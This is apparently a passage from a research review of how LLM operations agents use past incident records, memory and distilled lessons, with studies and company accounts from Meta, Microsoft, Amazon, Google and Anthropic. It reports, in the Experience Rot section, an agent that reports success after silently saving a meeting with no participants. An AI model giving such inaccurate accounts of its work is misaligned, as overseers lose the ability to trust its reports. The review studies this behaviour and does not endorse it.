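The study whose records most resemble human postmortems reports the highest score. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (Guan, Xu and Rogers, 2026) used old bug reports from Dataverse, open-source software that universities use to hold research data. Developers had discussed and resolved these bugs in public. A language model condensed each discussion into the symptom, the root cause and the fix, and the researchers discarded unclear cases. This left 1,172 issues for the test and 1,457 records in the store.

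For each issue, the agent received the three most similar records and had to name the cause. Another language model compared its answer with the recorded cause and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score was 0.238 with no history and 0.931 with the structured records. It was 0.325 when the agent searched ordinary chunks of the same discussions, and 0.526 with a graph based on the official documentation.

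Answers left in the store could explain little of this high score. Guan and colleagues say they removed each issue's own record from the index before testing that issue. The store held 1,457 records from about 1,396 issues, because some issues had produced more than one, so a second record could have remained if the researchers removed only one per issue. That could affect at most about 60 issues.

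Other reports of the same bug are a more serious problem. If two users reported the same bug, the agent could find the answer to one report in the other. The retrieved records had an average cosine similarity of 0.880 to the new issue, and the similarity was at least 0.90 for 55 per cent of issues, which is very high for descriptions of unrelated bugs. Because the researchers removed only the issue itself, the agent could also consult bugs that developers resolved later, which would be impossible during a real incident.

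For these reasons, the score of 0.931 is weak evidence of how well an agent would diagnose its next outage. To score so well, the agent must have found the cause of most bugs in a record of some other issue, and real incidents probably don't repeat that often. The comparison with chunks is also doubtful, because there were only 1,147 chunks, fewer than the number of issues, so the chunk version may have had less history to search.

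The study shows that an agent can make good use of human records when a close match exists and the cause and fix are easy to find. People checked 123 of the issues by hand and agreed with the scoring. But the study used bug reports rather than outage postmortems, and the agent only had to explain the bug, without querying a failing system or repairing anything.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Most of these experiments give the agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), presents about sixty faults within an hour, with around six active at any moment. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes. The agent wakes every two minutes, reads the alerts and has to decide which belong together, what caused them and what to do. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

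This benchmark does not isolate the effect of incident history. Its RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) method retrieves current logs and traces, not past incidents. The closest comparison is between ReAct, an agent that starts a new conversation each time with a list of alerts and open incidents, and ORBIT, which also keeps an agenda, lessons and repair recipes. With the Kimi K2.5 model, ORBIT scored 25.6 and ReAct scored 25.4. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ORBIT scored 25.9 and ReAct scored 16.3.

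Those extra points don't show whether memory helps, because ORBIT earned nearly all its points from fixed code that groups alerts. It correctly located less than 1 per cent of the faults. It saves a repair recipe only after a confirmed repair, and it had no confirmed repairs, so it presumably had no recipes to use.

The results suggest that a good incident history might help agents choose the right remedy. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of faults while they were active. Agents that acted usually chose the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work, and a specific playbook is meant to supply one that does. A generic playbook would not be enough. One of the ten methods was a fixed table with a standard action for each type of alert, such as restarting a service or undoing its last release, and it repaired only 2.4 per cent of faults.

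### How often must incidents recur?

Memory saves work on recurring faults and adds some on novel ones, so its value depends on how many incidents recur. The figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough calculation. On a recurring fault, memory saved 3.2 million of 5.4 million tokens. Suppose a novel fault would also take 5.4 million without memory. An extra 17.7 per cent is then about 0.96 million. If a share $p$ of incidents recur, memory breaks even when

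$$3.2\,p = 0.96\,(1-p)$$

so $p = 0.96 / 4.16$, or about 23 per cent. A company where more than 23 per cent of incidents have a cause already in the store would save tokens overall.

The break-even calculation assumes that novel and recurring faults take the same number of tokens to begin with. If novel faults took twice as many, which is plausible, the break-even share would rise to 37 per cent. The calculation also treats medians as averages and leaves out the potentially large number of tokens used to write the memory. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, one round of learning and testing used 2.3 million tokens, as many as about 22 diagnoses.

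Published recurrence rates fall on both sides of 23 per cent, partly because they measure different things. *How to Mitigate the Incident?* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studied two years of incidents in 18 large Microsoft services and found that only 27.2 per cent had a recorded troubleshooting guide. Of those, 36.2 per cent occurred at least twice, a figure that Huang and colleagues cite.

Even within the group, memory could have helped only with repeats, because a fault's cause is not yet in the store when it first occurs, so 36.2 per cent is not the share it could have helped with. If 36.2 per cent of incidents belong to faults that each occurred exactly twice, half of those incidents are first occurrences and only 18 per cent of all incidents are repeats, which is below the break-even point. But the figure could also mean that 36.2 per cent of distinct faults recurred. If each of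 those occurred twice and the rest once, 100 faults would produce about 136 incidents, of which 36 would be repeats. That is 27 per cent, just above the break-even point. Either share would be higher if some faults occurred more than twice.

Repeats probably made up a smaller share of all Microsoft incidents, since engineers have more reason to write a guide for a fault they expect to see again. If incidents without guides never recurred, the share would be between 5 and 10 per cent. Some surely do recur, but Jiang and colleagues give no rate for them. In Zhang and colleagues' later Microsoft data, 19 per cent of incidents had a very close match, but this is only a rough indication of how many were repeats, because they matched in wording and not necessarily in cause.

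At the other extreme, *Incident Memory* (2026) reports that playbooks extracted from past incidents covered 84.3 per cent of incidents in one data set. But at ten incidents a week, they covered half of all incidents within the first week. Ten incidents can hardly include half of the specific causes a company will ever face, so the playbooks must describe very broad types of incident. Almost any incident can count as a repeat if the types are broad enough, as with the GitHub outage that was either old or new depending on how it was described.

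For many companies, however, time will matter more than token count. Tian and colleagues paid about four dollars for 6.5 million tokens with Kimi K2.5. At that rate, the extra million tokens for a novel fault would cost about 60 cents, and even with a much more expensive model they would cost little compared with a serious outage. In the test by Li and colleagues, memory saved about five minutes on a typical recurring fault and added no measurable time on a novel one. The time saved would make memory worth having even if few incidents recurred, as long as the agent kept rejecting playbooks that did not apply.

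## Should an agent keep the full record or a distilled lesson?

An agent should probably keep the full record of each incident and treat any lesson drawn from it as provisional. Lessons reduce how much the agent has to read, and correct ones help a lot. But a wrong lesson can mislead the agent repeatedly, and it is hard to check without the record it came from.

An agent's full record is its trajectory. A lesson is anything shorter that a person or model infers from it, such as a rule, a summary or a playbook. From Cloudflare's 2025 outage, an agent might conclude that if a network keeps failing and recovering, the newest configuration file is probably bad. That rule fits on one line and could apply to many systems. But it omits that the network kept recovering because engineers were updating a database gradually, so an agent might apply it to an overloaded server that keeps restarting. The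 full record includes this detail among hours of telemetry. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, argues for distilling because distilling separates the useful logic from the noise of a particular run.

A postmortem has some of the full record and some distilled lessons, since it usually contains both a timeline and conclusions. But none of the experiments below used postmortems. Most used agents' records of their own work on tasks quite unlike outages.

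### Copying old mistakes

A full record shows what an agent did, including any mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past runs as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

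| Runs added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new. The agents tended to imitate what they retrieved, and the more a new task resembled an old one, the more the new answer resembled the old answer. This helps when the old answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent often repeated the error and the software stored the new run as another bad example, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. To measure it, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the errors corrected. The corrected version did better, and its lead grew over time when the agent stored every run or only those a model had approved.

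Deleting records helped only when the results were judged reliably. One policy removed any record that had been used as an example several times with poor average results. This raised the three scores to 42.7, 51.8 and 67.7 per cent when the researchers judged results against the known answers. The driving agent lost three points and the network agent more than seven when a language model did the judging, apparently because it sometimes removed good examples.

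Operations agents rarely have known answers to check their results against. A service may recover by itself just after an agent restarts something irrelevant, and the run will look like a success. By the time engineers write a postmortem, they have usually checked whether the action caused the recovery, so their verdict is probably closer to the strict judge's than to the lenient one's.

### How a deleted rule can come back

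An agent that also stores lessons can preserve an error in another way, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls error reproduction. For example, the agent at the online shop whose new release lowered its limit on database connections might have stored a faulty rule that restarting the shop's programs cures database timeouts.

1. An alert reports timeouts, and the agent retrieves the rule.
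2. The agent restarts the programs. This closes their open connections, so the timeouts stop for an hour.
3. The software saves the run, which shows a restart followed by a recovery.
4. The agent later looks through its recent runs for lessons and again concludes that a restart cures timeouts.

If an engineer deletes the original rule after the third step, the agent can derive it again from the saved run. To remove the error, the engineer would also have to correct or delete the run and any other rules the agent had drawn from it.

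Wang and colleagues propose a method they call Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores only its runs and their outcomes. For each new task it retrieves a few similar runs. It either reads them directly or writes guidance from them, in the form of actions to copy, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid. It discards the guidance after the task. To choose among these four options, it usually picks the one with the highest score

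$$U = \hat{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the option's average success on similar past tasks, minus a small charge if it needs an extra model call. $N$ is the number of those past tasks, $n$ is how many of them used the option, and $c$ controls how strongly the agent favours options it has seldom tried. In the researchers' illustration, the agent has to heat an egg. A list of mistakes to avoid scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, and reading the old runs directly scores 0.64. The agent therefore writes the list, which includes a warning not to heat an object before picking it up.

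The researchers tested the method on household chores in a text game, online shopping and simulated school science, so the results may not carry over to outages. Each agent practised on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds. The table shows its success rate (in per cent) on separate tasks after the last round, averaged over three repetitions.

| Model | Task | Stored runs | Stored lessons | Both stored | Stored runs, fresh guidance |
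|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| | Shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| | Science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| | Shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| | Science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| | Shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
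| | Science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Fresh guidance did best in eight of the nine rows, but its advantage is not always secure. Gemma did better on science when the store held both runs and lessons. It also did slightly better on household chores, at 98.0 per cent, with Reflexion, an older method in which an agent keeps written reflections on its attempts. For Llama on shopping, the gain over stored runs was only one point.

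Qwen's gain on shopping also depended on the settings. The researchers report results for eight alternatives, which changed, for example, how many runs the agent retrieved or how quickly it discounted old results. With these settings, Qwen scored between 44.7 and 50.0 per cent on shopping, lower than with stored runs alone. On household chores, it scored higher than with stored runs alone under all eight.

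In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance in both versions, and the only difference was whether the software discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Storing it cut Llama's success rate on household chores from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent. Qwen's fell much less, from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent.

Stored lessons did harm in these tests, but there is only weak evidence that they did so by leading the agent to write more harmful lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons that were associated with lower success when the agent retrieved them. In most settings, new lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because an agent will often fail at them whatever lessons it retrieves.

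Correct lessons can be very useful, but it is difficult to tell which ones are correct. In a small test on 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen succeeded 23 per cent of the time with no lessons, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with wrong ones.

### Lessons with the evidence attached

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise. Its system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a short account of the run behind it and to the run itself. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the original run if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

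Across eight sets of tasks, from text games to customer service, the agent averaged 79.5 out of 100 with no memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. The links helped most after a failure. When a failed attempt led the agent to look up a specific fact, it scored 17 points higher than the version without links. Each task cost about 17 per cent more.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often an agent with memory failed at tasks it usually solved without memory. The links reduced this rate from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. Some of these failures are due to chance, since rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7 per cent. A language model examined 355 of these failures under five memory systems and attributed about half to something the agent had taken from memory, most often a lesson that was wrong.

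Stored lessons helped in the experiments by Lee and colleagues but mostly hurt in those by Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues built the store once, from runs made without memory, and never updated it, so a faulty lesson could not affect the records used to write later lessons. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Lee and colleagues did not test an agent that had the runs but no lessons, so their results show that links improve lessons but leave open whether an agent with good records also needs lessons.

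How far an agent's lessons should be condensed depends on the model. At IBM, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, drew 290 short lessons from an agent's runs in simulated apps. Condensing these into twelve general rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 2.9 percentage points. Merging only near-duplicates, which left 191 lessons, raised it by 9.5. Of those 191, 144 each came from a single original lesson, and a summariser tends to drop such details because they came up only once. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected lessons than with all 199 of its own (55.4 against 51.2 per cent).

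A lesson that turns up often may still be wrong. Several runs had led to the rule that an agent should keep fetching pages of results until one contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it took the first page for the last and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the rule by hand, and they advise against running such a memory unattended until it can detect wrong or outdated lessons.

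### Knowledge that goes out of date

A lesson can also become wrong after the agent stores it, because the system changes. Suppose the agent learned to fix a full disk by emptying a folder of temporary files. If another service has since started keeping its data in that folder, the same fix would destroy that data.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes without notice. In one case, after an agent had used a calendar successfully, they renamed the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name but still used the old one. The calendar ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported success.

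The documentation did not explain other changes, such as whether priority 1 was now the highest or the lowest. In tests of these changes, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and agents with outdated experience succeeded only 23 per cent of the time.

Outdated notes did less harm than outdated full records. When the agent had the whole earlier conversation, outdated experience lowered its success by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience. When it had only notes or saved scripts, the loss was 20 to 30 points, and it consulted the documentation more often. Announcing the update hardly helped in either case. The reliable remedy was to make the agent read back the result of its action and correct any mistake, which more than doubled the number of model calls. An operations agent can also check whether a service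 has recovered, but that check would come too late to save deleted data.

The system in *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) stores each answer with the facts it depended on, and looks those facts up again before reusing the answer. When the researchers silently changed data that the answers depended on, the success rate with ordinary retrieval fell from 83 to 18 per cent. With the checks it fell from 81 to 71 per cent, slightly above the 69 per cent for an agent with no memory. Because the researchers made these changes deliberately, the figures measure how much damage stale knowledge does, not how common it is.

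The September 2026 paper *Incident Memory* takes another approach, in which different kinds of fact lose weight at different speeds. A fact's score is

$$R = s \cdot 2^{-t/\tau}$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the query, $t$ is its age and $\tau$ is the half-life for that kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | Example | Half-life | Weight left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How a database table is organised | 5 years | 87% |
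| Behavioural | Seasonal patterns | 2 years | 71% |
| Contextual | How a team works | 90 days | 6% |
| Ephemeral | Notes on one incident | 7 days | Almost none |

On an artificial store of 1,000 facts, 53 per cent of the top five results were relevant with these half-lives, compared with 46 per cent when facts did not age and 39 per cent when all facts aged at the same rate. Using a single rate can therefore give worse results than using none, which is a reason for caution about systems like RCACopilot that apply one steep discount to every old incident. But the separate rates depend on correct labels. A temporary workaround filed as a structural fact will stay near the top of the results for years.

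*Incident Memory* also reports that its system never returned a stale fact, while a plain store did so in 36 per cent of cases. This follows from the design, since the system returns only the newest fact of each kind on a topic. It would still return an outdated fact if nobody had recorded the change.

### The playbook that an agent needs once a year

Old playbooks may be worth keeping even when nobody is using them. A playbook that saves three hours once a year saves more time than one that saves two minutes every week (180 minutes a year against 104). Li and colleagues keep unused playbooks for this reason, but they did not test whether doing so helps. The closest evidence is the value of the one-off lessons at IBM, but an agent may need a lesson more than rarely even if it came up only once in practice.

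By contrast, experiments by Xiong and colleagues seem to support deleting some records. When they removed records that the agents had hardly used over the previous 200 or 300 tasks, the stores shrank by at least 60 per cent and scores never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. But an average over many tasks is a poor measure of performance on rare ones. If one task in 500 needed a deleted record, the score would barely change, whereas a single long outage can cost a company more than all its short ones.

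*Incident Memory* needs at least three past cases to produce a playbook, so rare incidents get none. It also has no direct way to detect that a change to the system has made a playbook obsolete.

A rarely used playbook is also more likely to be out of date, because the system has had longer to change since anyone last tried it. A company should therefore keep it but have the agent test it against the live system before acting. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an incident agent at Meta, recommends giving stored procedures owners and version numbers, and retiring them when they become stale.

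### Which form to use when

Full records are safer to store than distilled lessons when an agent keeps learning from its own work and nobody checks its conclusions, because they make it possible to trace a lesson to its source and draw a better one. Storing full records does not require the agent to search them in full during an outage, which halved its success in the test by Li and colleagues. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the agents that did well with stored runs read only a few at a time, from tasks of at most 50 steps.

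The evidence for distilled lessons is stronger when faults recur and each lesson is tested before the agent relies on it. In tests, Li and colleagues found that playbooks saved time only on recurring faults, and Huang and colleagues found that untested lessons did more harm than good.

A company that has postmortems can keep both the full record and the distilled lesson with little extra work. It can write a short playbook for each fault that is likely to return and link it to the full postmortem, with its timeline and evidence. Engineers leave and organisations forget past incidents, so a few years later that link may be the only way to find out why the playbook calls for a restart and whether the reason still holds.

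## What have companies found in production?

Companies that use operations agents report faster responses and useful diagnoses, but none has measured how much of this comes from past incidents. The most detailed results, from Meta, suggest that procedures written by its engineers help agents more than searching old incidents does.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI products. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic sell the kind of agent they describe, and Google sells AI models and tools. Meta built its agent for its own use, but its engineers are assessing their own work.

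### Why Meta rewrites its postmortems

*Diviner*, an October 2026 paper by engineers at Meta, describes an agent of the same name that investigates failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. The agent has assisted with several thousand incidents. It only gives advice, and people choose and carry out every mitigation.

Meta's engineers warn that incident reports "are not ready-to-use memory". A postmortem mixes what responders could see during the outage with what they worked out later. For example, Cloudflare's 2025 postmortem names an oversized configuration file as the cause, but the engineers took two hours to become confident of that. An agent that reads the whole document during a similar outage may look for another bad file. Irrelevant details in a full report can also distract it.

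Meta's software condenses each reviewed incident into a failure signature, a short summary of the context, symptoms, cause, mitigation, and the evidence that distinguished this cause from others. It makes separate embeddings for the context, symptoms, cause and repair, so it can compare new symptoms with old symptoms alone. It then filters or reorders the matches by features such as the service and type of failure, and passes a few to the agent.

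The engineers who own each service add the procedures. A skill explains how to do one check and interpret the result. A workflow links skills into a strategy for one class of incident. Every skill and workflow has an owner and a defined scope.

Engineers developed one workflow from a series of incidents in which servers suddenly rejected more requests. The cause might be a failure in another service, test traffic, a software change or requests in an incompatible format. The affected service and the recent changes differed each time, so the cause of one incident was a poor guide to the cause of the next. But the checks that distinguished these causes were useful every time, and engineers wrote them down. After the workflow had been revised several times, Diviner could trace later incidents of this kind to their source within minutes.

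### Live evidence and tested updates

At the start of an investigation, Diviner's lead agent chooses a workflow and retrieves a few failure signatures. It turns these into questions and gives each to a helper agent. The lead agent also keeps a list of hypotheses, marks each as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the evidence. An old incident can suggest a hypothesis, but only evidence from the current incident can support it. This rule guards against the problem Li and colleagues found, in which an agent kept the explanation from an old record despite later evidence.

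The system also distinguishes an empty result from a failed query. If a helper checks whether anyone changed a service in the past hour and finds no changes, that counts against a recent change as the cause. A query that times out provides no evidence about the cause. Before Diviner reports a conclusion, another agent checks it against the evidence and sends unsupported claims back for further investigation.

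After the incident, a language model compares the agent's trajectory with the outcome that engineers have reviewed. When a failure recurs, the system proposes the smallest change that might fix it, such as a new check in a skill, a different order of checks in a workflow, or a correction to a misleading signature.

Each proposal has to pass a replay test. The old and new versions receive the same alert and saved tool responses from a past incident, but not the postmortem. The new version must do better on the cases that prompted the change and not meaningfully worse on other relevant cases. The owner then reads the proposed change and the test results, and approves, revises or rejects the change. Huang and colleagues used similar tests, but their system did not need a person's approval.

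Meta has run this process more than 100 times, producing about 30 proposals for new skills. Owners accepted 90 per cent of the proposals that passed the tests and reached them. Updated skills scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than before.

Meta's engineers say they have not shown that updates improve later investigations. That would require comparing old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to write or test the updates. Part of the gain could be chance, because the process selects skills that have recently done badly.

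### Diviner's results

Meta scored Diviner only on investigations for which engineers had established a reliable answer. Diviner found the exact cause in 45 per cent of them. In 60 per cent, it narrowed the search to the right part of the system or the right kind of failure. It typically took seven minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and 15 to reach a conclusion.

Diviner found the exact cause of 55 per cent of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but only 25 per cent of failures from experiments, in which Meta tries a change on some users. Meta's engineers attribute the weak results largely to missing data. To trace a failure to an experiment, the agent needs to know who received the change and when, which old postmortems cannot tell it about a new incident.

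When Diviner assisted with an incident, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52 per cent shorter in teams that had written their own skills and workflows, but only 0 to 10 per cent shorter in teams that had not. The design implies that teams without custom procedures could still search the old incidents. If so, the search alone saved them little time.

However, both figures come from observational comparisons, so other differences may explain them. Teams that write procedures may have more staff, better telemetry or incidents that are easier to understand. Meta also recently began running Diviner on early alerts, before an incident officially opens. This typically made its results available about half an hour sooner, which may account for some of the time saved.

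In a more controlled test, Claude, Anthropic's model, investigated the same past incidents with and without the Diviner system. Diviner raised the average score for exact diagnosis by 11 percentage points, to 30 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain was 3 to 20 points), and roughly halved Claude's running time. It did not clearly change how often Claude found a useful direction or how well evidence supported Claude's claims.

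This test shows that the whole system helps, but it does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The version with Diviner had failure signatures, skills, workflows, helper agents and rules about evidence, and the other version had none of them. To measure what old incidents contribute, Meta would have to rerun the test with only the signatures removed.

### A randomised comparison at Google

Google has better evidence that an agent's advice saves time, though the saving is smaller. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a system that uses monitoring data, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents to give the on-call engineer one likely cause and some ways to check it. In an A/B test, the average time to mitigation was 10 per cent lower with the system than without it.

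Most companies have too few incidents to reliably detect such a small change in an average, but Google probably has enough. If it assigned the help at random, as A/B tests normally do, easier incidents or better teams are also unlikely to explain the result.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues attribute a reduction of about 44 per cent to another tool, which builds a dashboard for each incident, but they do not explain how they made the comparison. Both tools use past incidents alongside several other sources, so neither figure isolates the effect of incident history.

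### Microsoft's graph of old tickets

In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues at Microsoft turned a year of cloud database incidents into a graph with more than 10,000 nodes. They used more than 1,300 tickets, which contained engineers' notes, database queries and results, and were not finished postmortems. A language model extracted the problems and the engineers' actions, then linked them to show which problem caused another, which action resolved a problem and which action came next.

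The agent finds the part of the graph that best fits the new incident, then chooses and runs some checks. If nothing there seems useful, it moves to another part. Engineers can correct the graph, and the agent uses the correction in its next run.

Zhu and colleagues report that the agent "reaches mitigation" in more than 90 per cent of 61 incidents that they had kept out of the graph. The agent's main tool can only read data, so this probably does not mean that it repaired the databases. In *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of what appears to be the same system, the same team measures the share of investigations that reach a conclusion, right or wrong, instead of stopping early.

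The fuller account compares the graph with a similarity search of incident summaries. The same kind of agent used each method on 93 incidents that happened after those in the graph.

| Measure | Incident summaries | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that reached a conclusion | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| Conclusions without support from the agent's own checks | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
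| Queries that returned data, per incident | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Tokens added by the first search | 32,000 | 3,900 |

The graph probably helped because it contained instructions for investigating incidents. Most of the agent's actions are database queries, and it ran four times as many successful queries with the graph as without it. Roy and colleagues found that incident reports often leave out such instructions. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. Every version had access to incident history, so the test compares two ways of storing that history and does not show how much having it helps.

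A good store was not enough on its own, either. The team gave the same graph to GitHub Copilot, a general agent they had not set up to explore it step by step, and 42 per cent of Copilot's conclusions lacked support. Copilot made one plan and followed it, while the team's own agent revised its plan after each round of checks.

Results were more modest in live use. Over twelve weeks, experts scored 62 of the conversations that on-call engineers had with the agent. The agent identified a definite cause in 26 per cent of them and produced useful evidence in another 71 per cent. The average usefulness score was 3.1 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues attribute 45 per cent of the failures to gaps in the graph, mostly new services and rare faults. In another 35 per cent, the telemetry had expired by the time the agent looked for it.

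Microsoft also sells an operations agent, Azure SRE Agent. The company says that its own services run more than 1,300 of these agents and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. These totals do not show how the same incidents would have gone without the agents.

### Two accounts from Amazon

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also uses Kiro to investigate server failures. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, says the agent starts with an index of 107 playbooks and opens one only when it matches the alert. It can also search hundreds of its past investigations. After a new kind of incident, it drafts a new playbook or a change to an existing one for engineers to review.

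In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted its findings less than 14 minutes later. It had ruled out several explanations but had not determined whether the cause was a software bug or a capacity problem. The findings saved the on-call engineer a lot of work, but the engineer still had to decide what to do next.

The team also had trouble with the agent's memory. The software that collects lessons once stored raw ticket comments as lessons, and the agent reused them. In another case, an outdated line in a document spread to several tickets. Xiong and colleagues found similar error propagation in their experiments. Somarouthu does not report how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

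D'Antonio and Xie (2025), from Amazon Web Services, give a less flattering account in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. They studied an agent that searched runbooks and its earlier responses to tickets. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and handled 232 tickets over 17 weeks. In the last nine weeks, it also compared its first response to each ticket with the actual resolution and suggested improvements to the runbooks.

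D'Antonio and Xie see a promising fall in resolution times, although they admit their measurements are not fully convincing. Their weekly figures give even less support for a fall. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the last nine. Engineers made 28 changes to the runbooks in the first period and 21 in the second, although the number of tickets had doubled and the agent was now suggesting changes. They report no figures from before the agent was introduced.

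The agent added little when the cause was entirely new. In one incident caused by a faulty internal library, the agent retrieved a loosely related runbook that did not help. An engineer solved the problem and then wrote the missing runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because this can reinforce a bad solution.

### Anthropic's use of Claude

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to investigate failures in the service that runs Claude. Palcuie described the results at the QCon London conference in March 2026. He says Claude cannot fix these incidents, although he now often consults it before he opens his dashboards.

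Claude was very good at finding evidence. On New Year's Eve, it investigated a rise in server errors and found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

Claude was much worse at explaining a common failure of the cache, where its servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed so they do not have to repeat the work for each new word. If the servers lose these results, they suddenly have much more to compute. On the graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear. Claude concluded every time that demand had grown and Anthropic needed more servers, when the engineers actually needed to repair the cache.

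Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions could prevent the mistake for this particular fault, but he found that Claude still confused correlation with causation in other situations. This fits the tests by Li and colleagues, in which memory helped with recurring faults but not with new ones.

Claude also drafts postmortems from chat messages and meeting transcripts. Palcuie finds the drafts readable and convincing but shallow. They tend to attribute an incident to one cause, such as a software release, and omit the conditions that allowed it to do damage. Claude has no information about, for example, why a team never tested its backup database. Anthropic's engineers now tell it to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and they do not treat a postmortem as official until someone has resolved every note. Palcuie warns of "garbage in,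 garbage out" if unchecked postmortems go back into the agent's input.

A later post, Anthropic's *Claude on call*, is more positive. Claude is now the first responder to failures in the systems that build and test the company's code. It produces half of its first analyses within 14 minutes, and in the quickest cases it identifies the cause within four. When 44 tests stopped running in one incident, Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had changed that morning and advised that it was safe to change it back.

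Here Claude keeps its own incident history in a file, which it reads before every new investigation. After each incident, it adds the cause, the repair and anything else worth remembering. Engineers move recurring patterns into its permanent instructions. One entry, drawn from an engineer's mistake, is a reminder to look at the data before forming a theory. Because this lesson is general, it could also help with novel faults.

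But Claude adds entries automatically, so this carries the risk that both Palcuie and the Amazon Web Services team warned about. Anthropic says Claude is not always right the first time, but gives no figure for its accuracy. The two Anthropic accounts are hard to compare because build and test failures may be easier to diagnose than failures in a live service, and because Anthropic has released stronger models since the talk. Claude may no longer misread the cache failure, but the post does not mention that failure.

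Palcuie also found that Claude could summarise postmortems that people had checked, to help engineers plan future work. The online fashion retailer Zalando has also used language models for this, analysing thousands of postmortems. Its *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (2025) reports that the models found recurring problems in the company's databases and other data stores, which showed engineers where investment might prevent further incidents. People still had to check the findings, because the models sometimes invented details or blamed the wrong component.

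## Does the agent recognise causes or match symptoms?

Operations agents partly match symptoms and partly recognise causes. The search that supplies their past incidents mostly matches symptoms, but the agents can then check whether an old cause applies to the new outage. They do this well in some tests, but in others they follow a misleading record. There is hardly any evidence on whether they can recognise an old cause behind new symptoms, which would be the clearest sign that they do more than match symptoms.

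### A two-by-two test

People who doubt that language models reason often say the models only match surface patterns. To test this on incidents, researchers could pair new incidents with old ones and sort the pairs by whether the symptoms are similar and whether the cause is the same. An agent that only matches symptoms would reuse the old diagnosis whenever the symptoms were similar, while one that recognises causes would reuse it whenever the cause was the same.

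| | Same cause | Different cause |
|---|---|---|
| Similar symptoms | **Repeat.** Both reuse the old diagnosis and are right. | **Decoy.** The symptom matcher reuses the old diagnosis and is wrong. The cause recogniser rejects it. |
| Different symptoms | **Disguised repeat.** The symptom matcher overlooks the old incident. The cause recogniser uses it. | **Unrelated.** Both ignore the old incident. |

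The online shop's earlier incident happened because a new release lowered its database connection limit. Incident A (the failing disk) is a decoy, with similar symptoms but a different cause. Incident B (the slow logins) is a disguised repeat, with the same cause but different symptoms. Only these two kinds of pair can distinguish an agent that matches symptoms from one that recognises causes, since both agents would get full marks on the other kinds.

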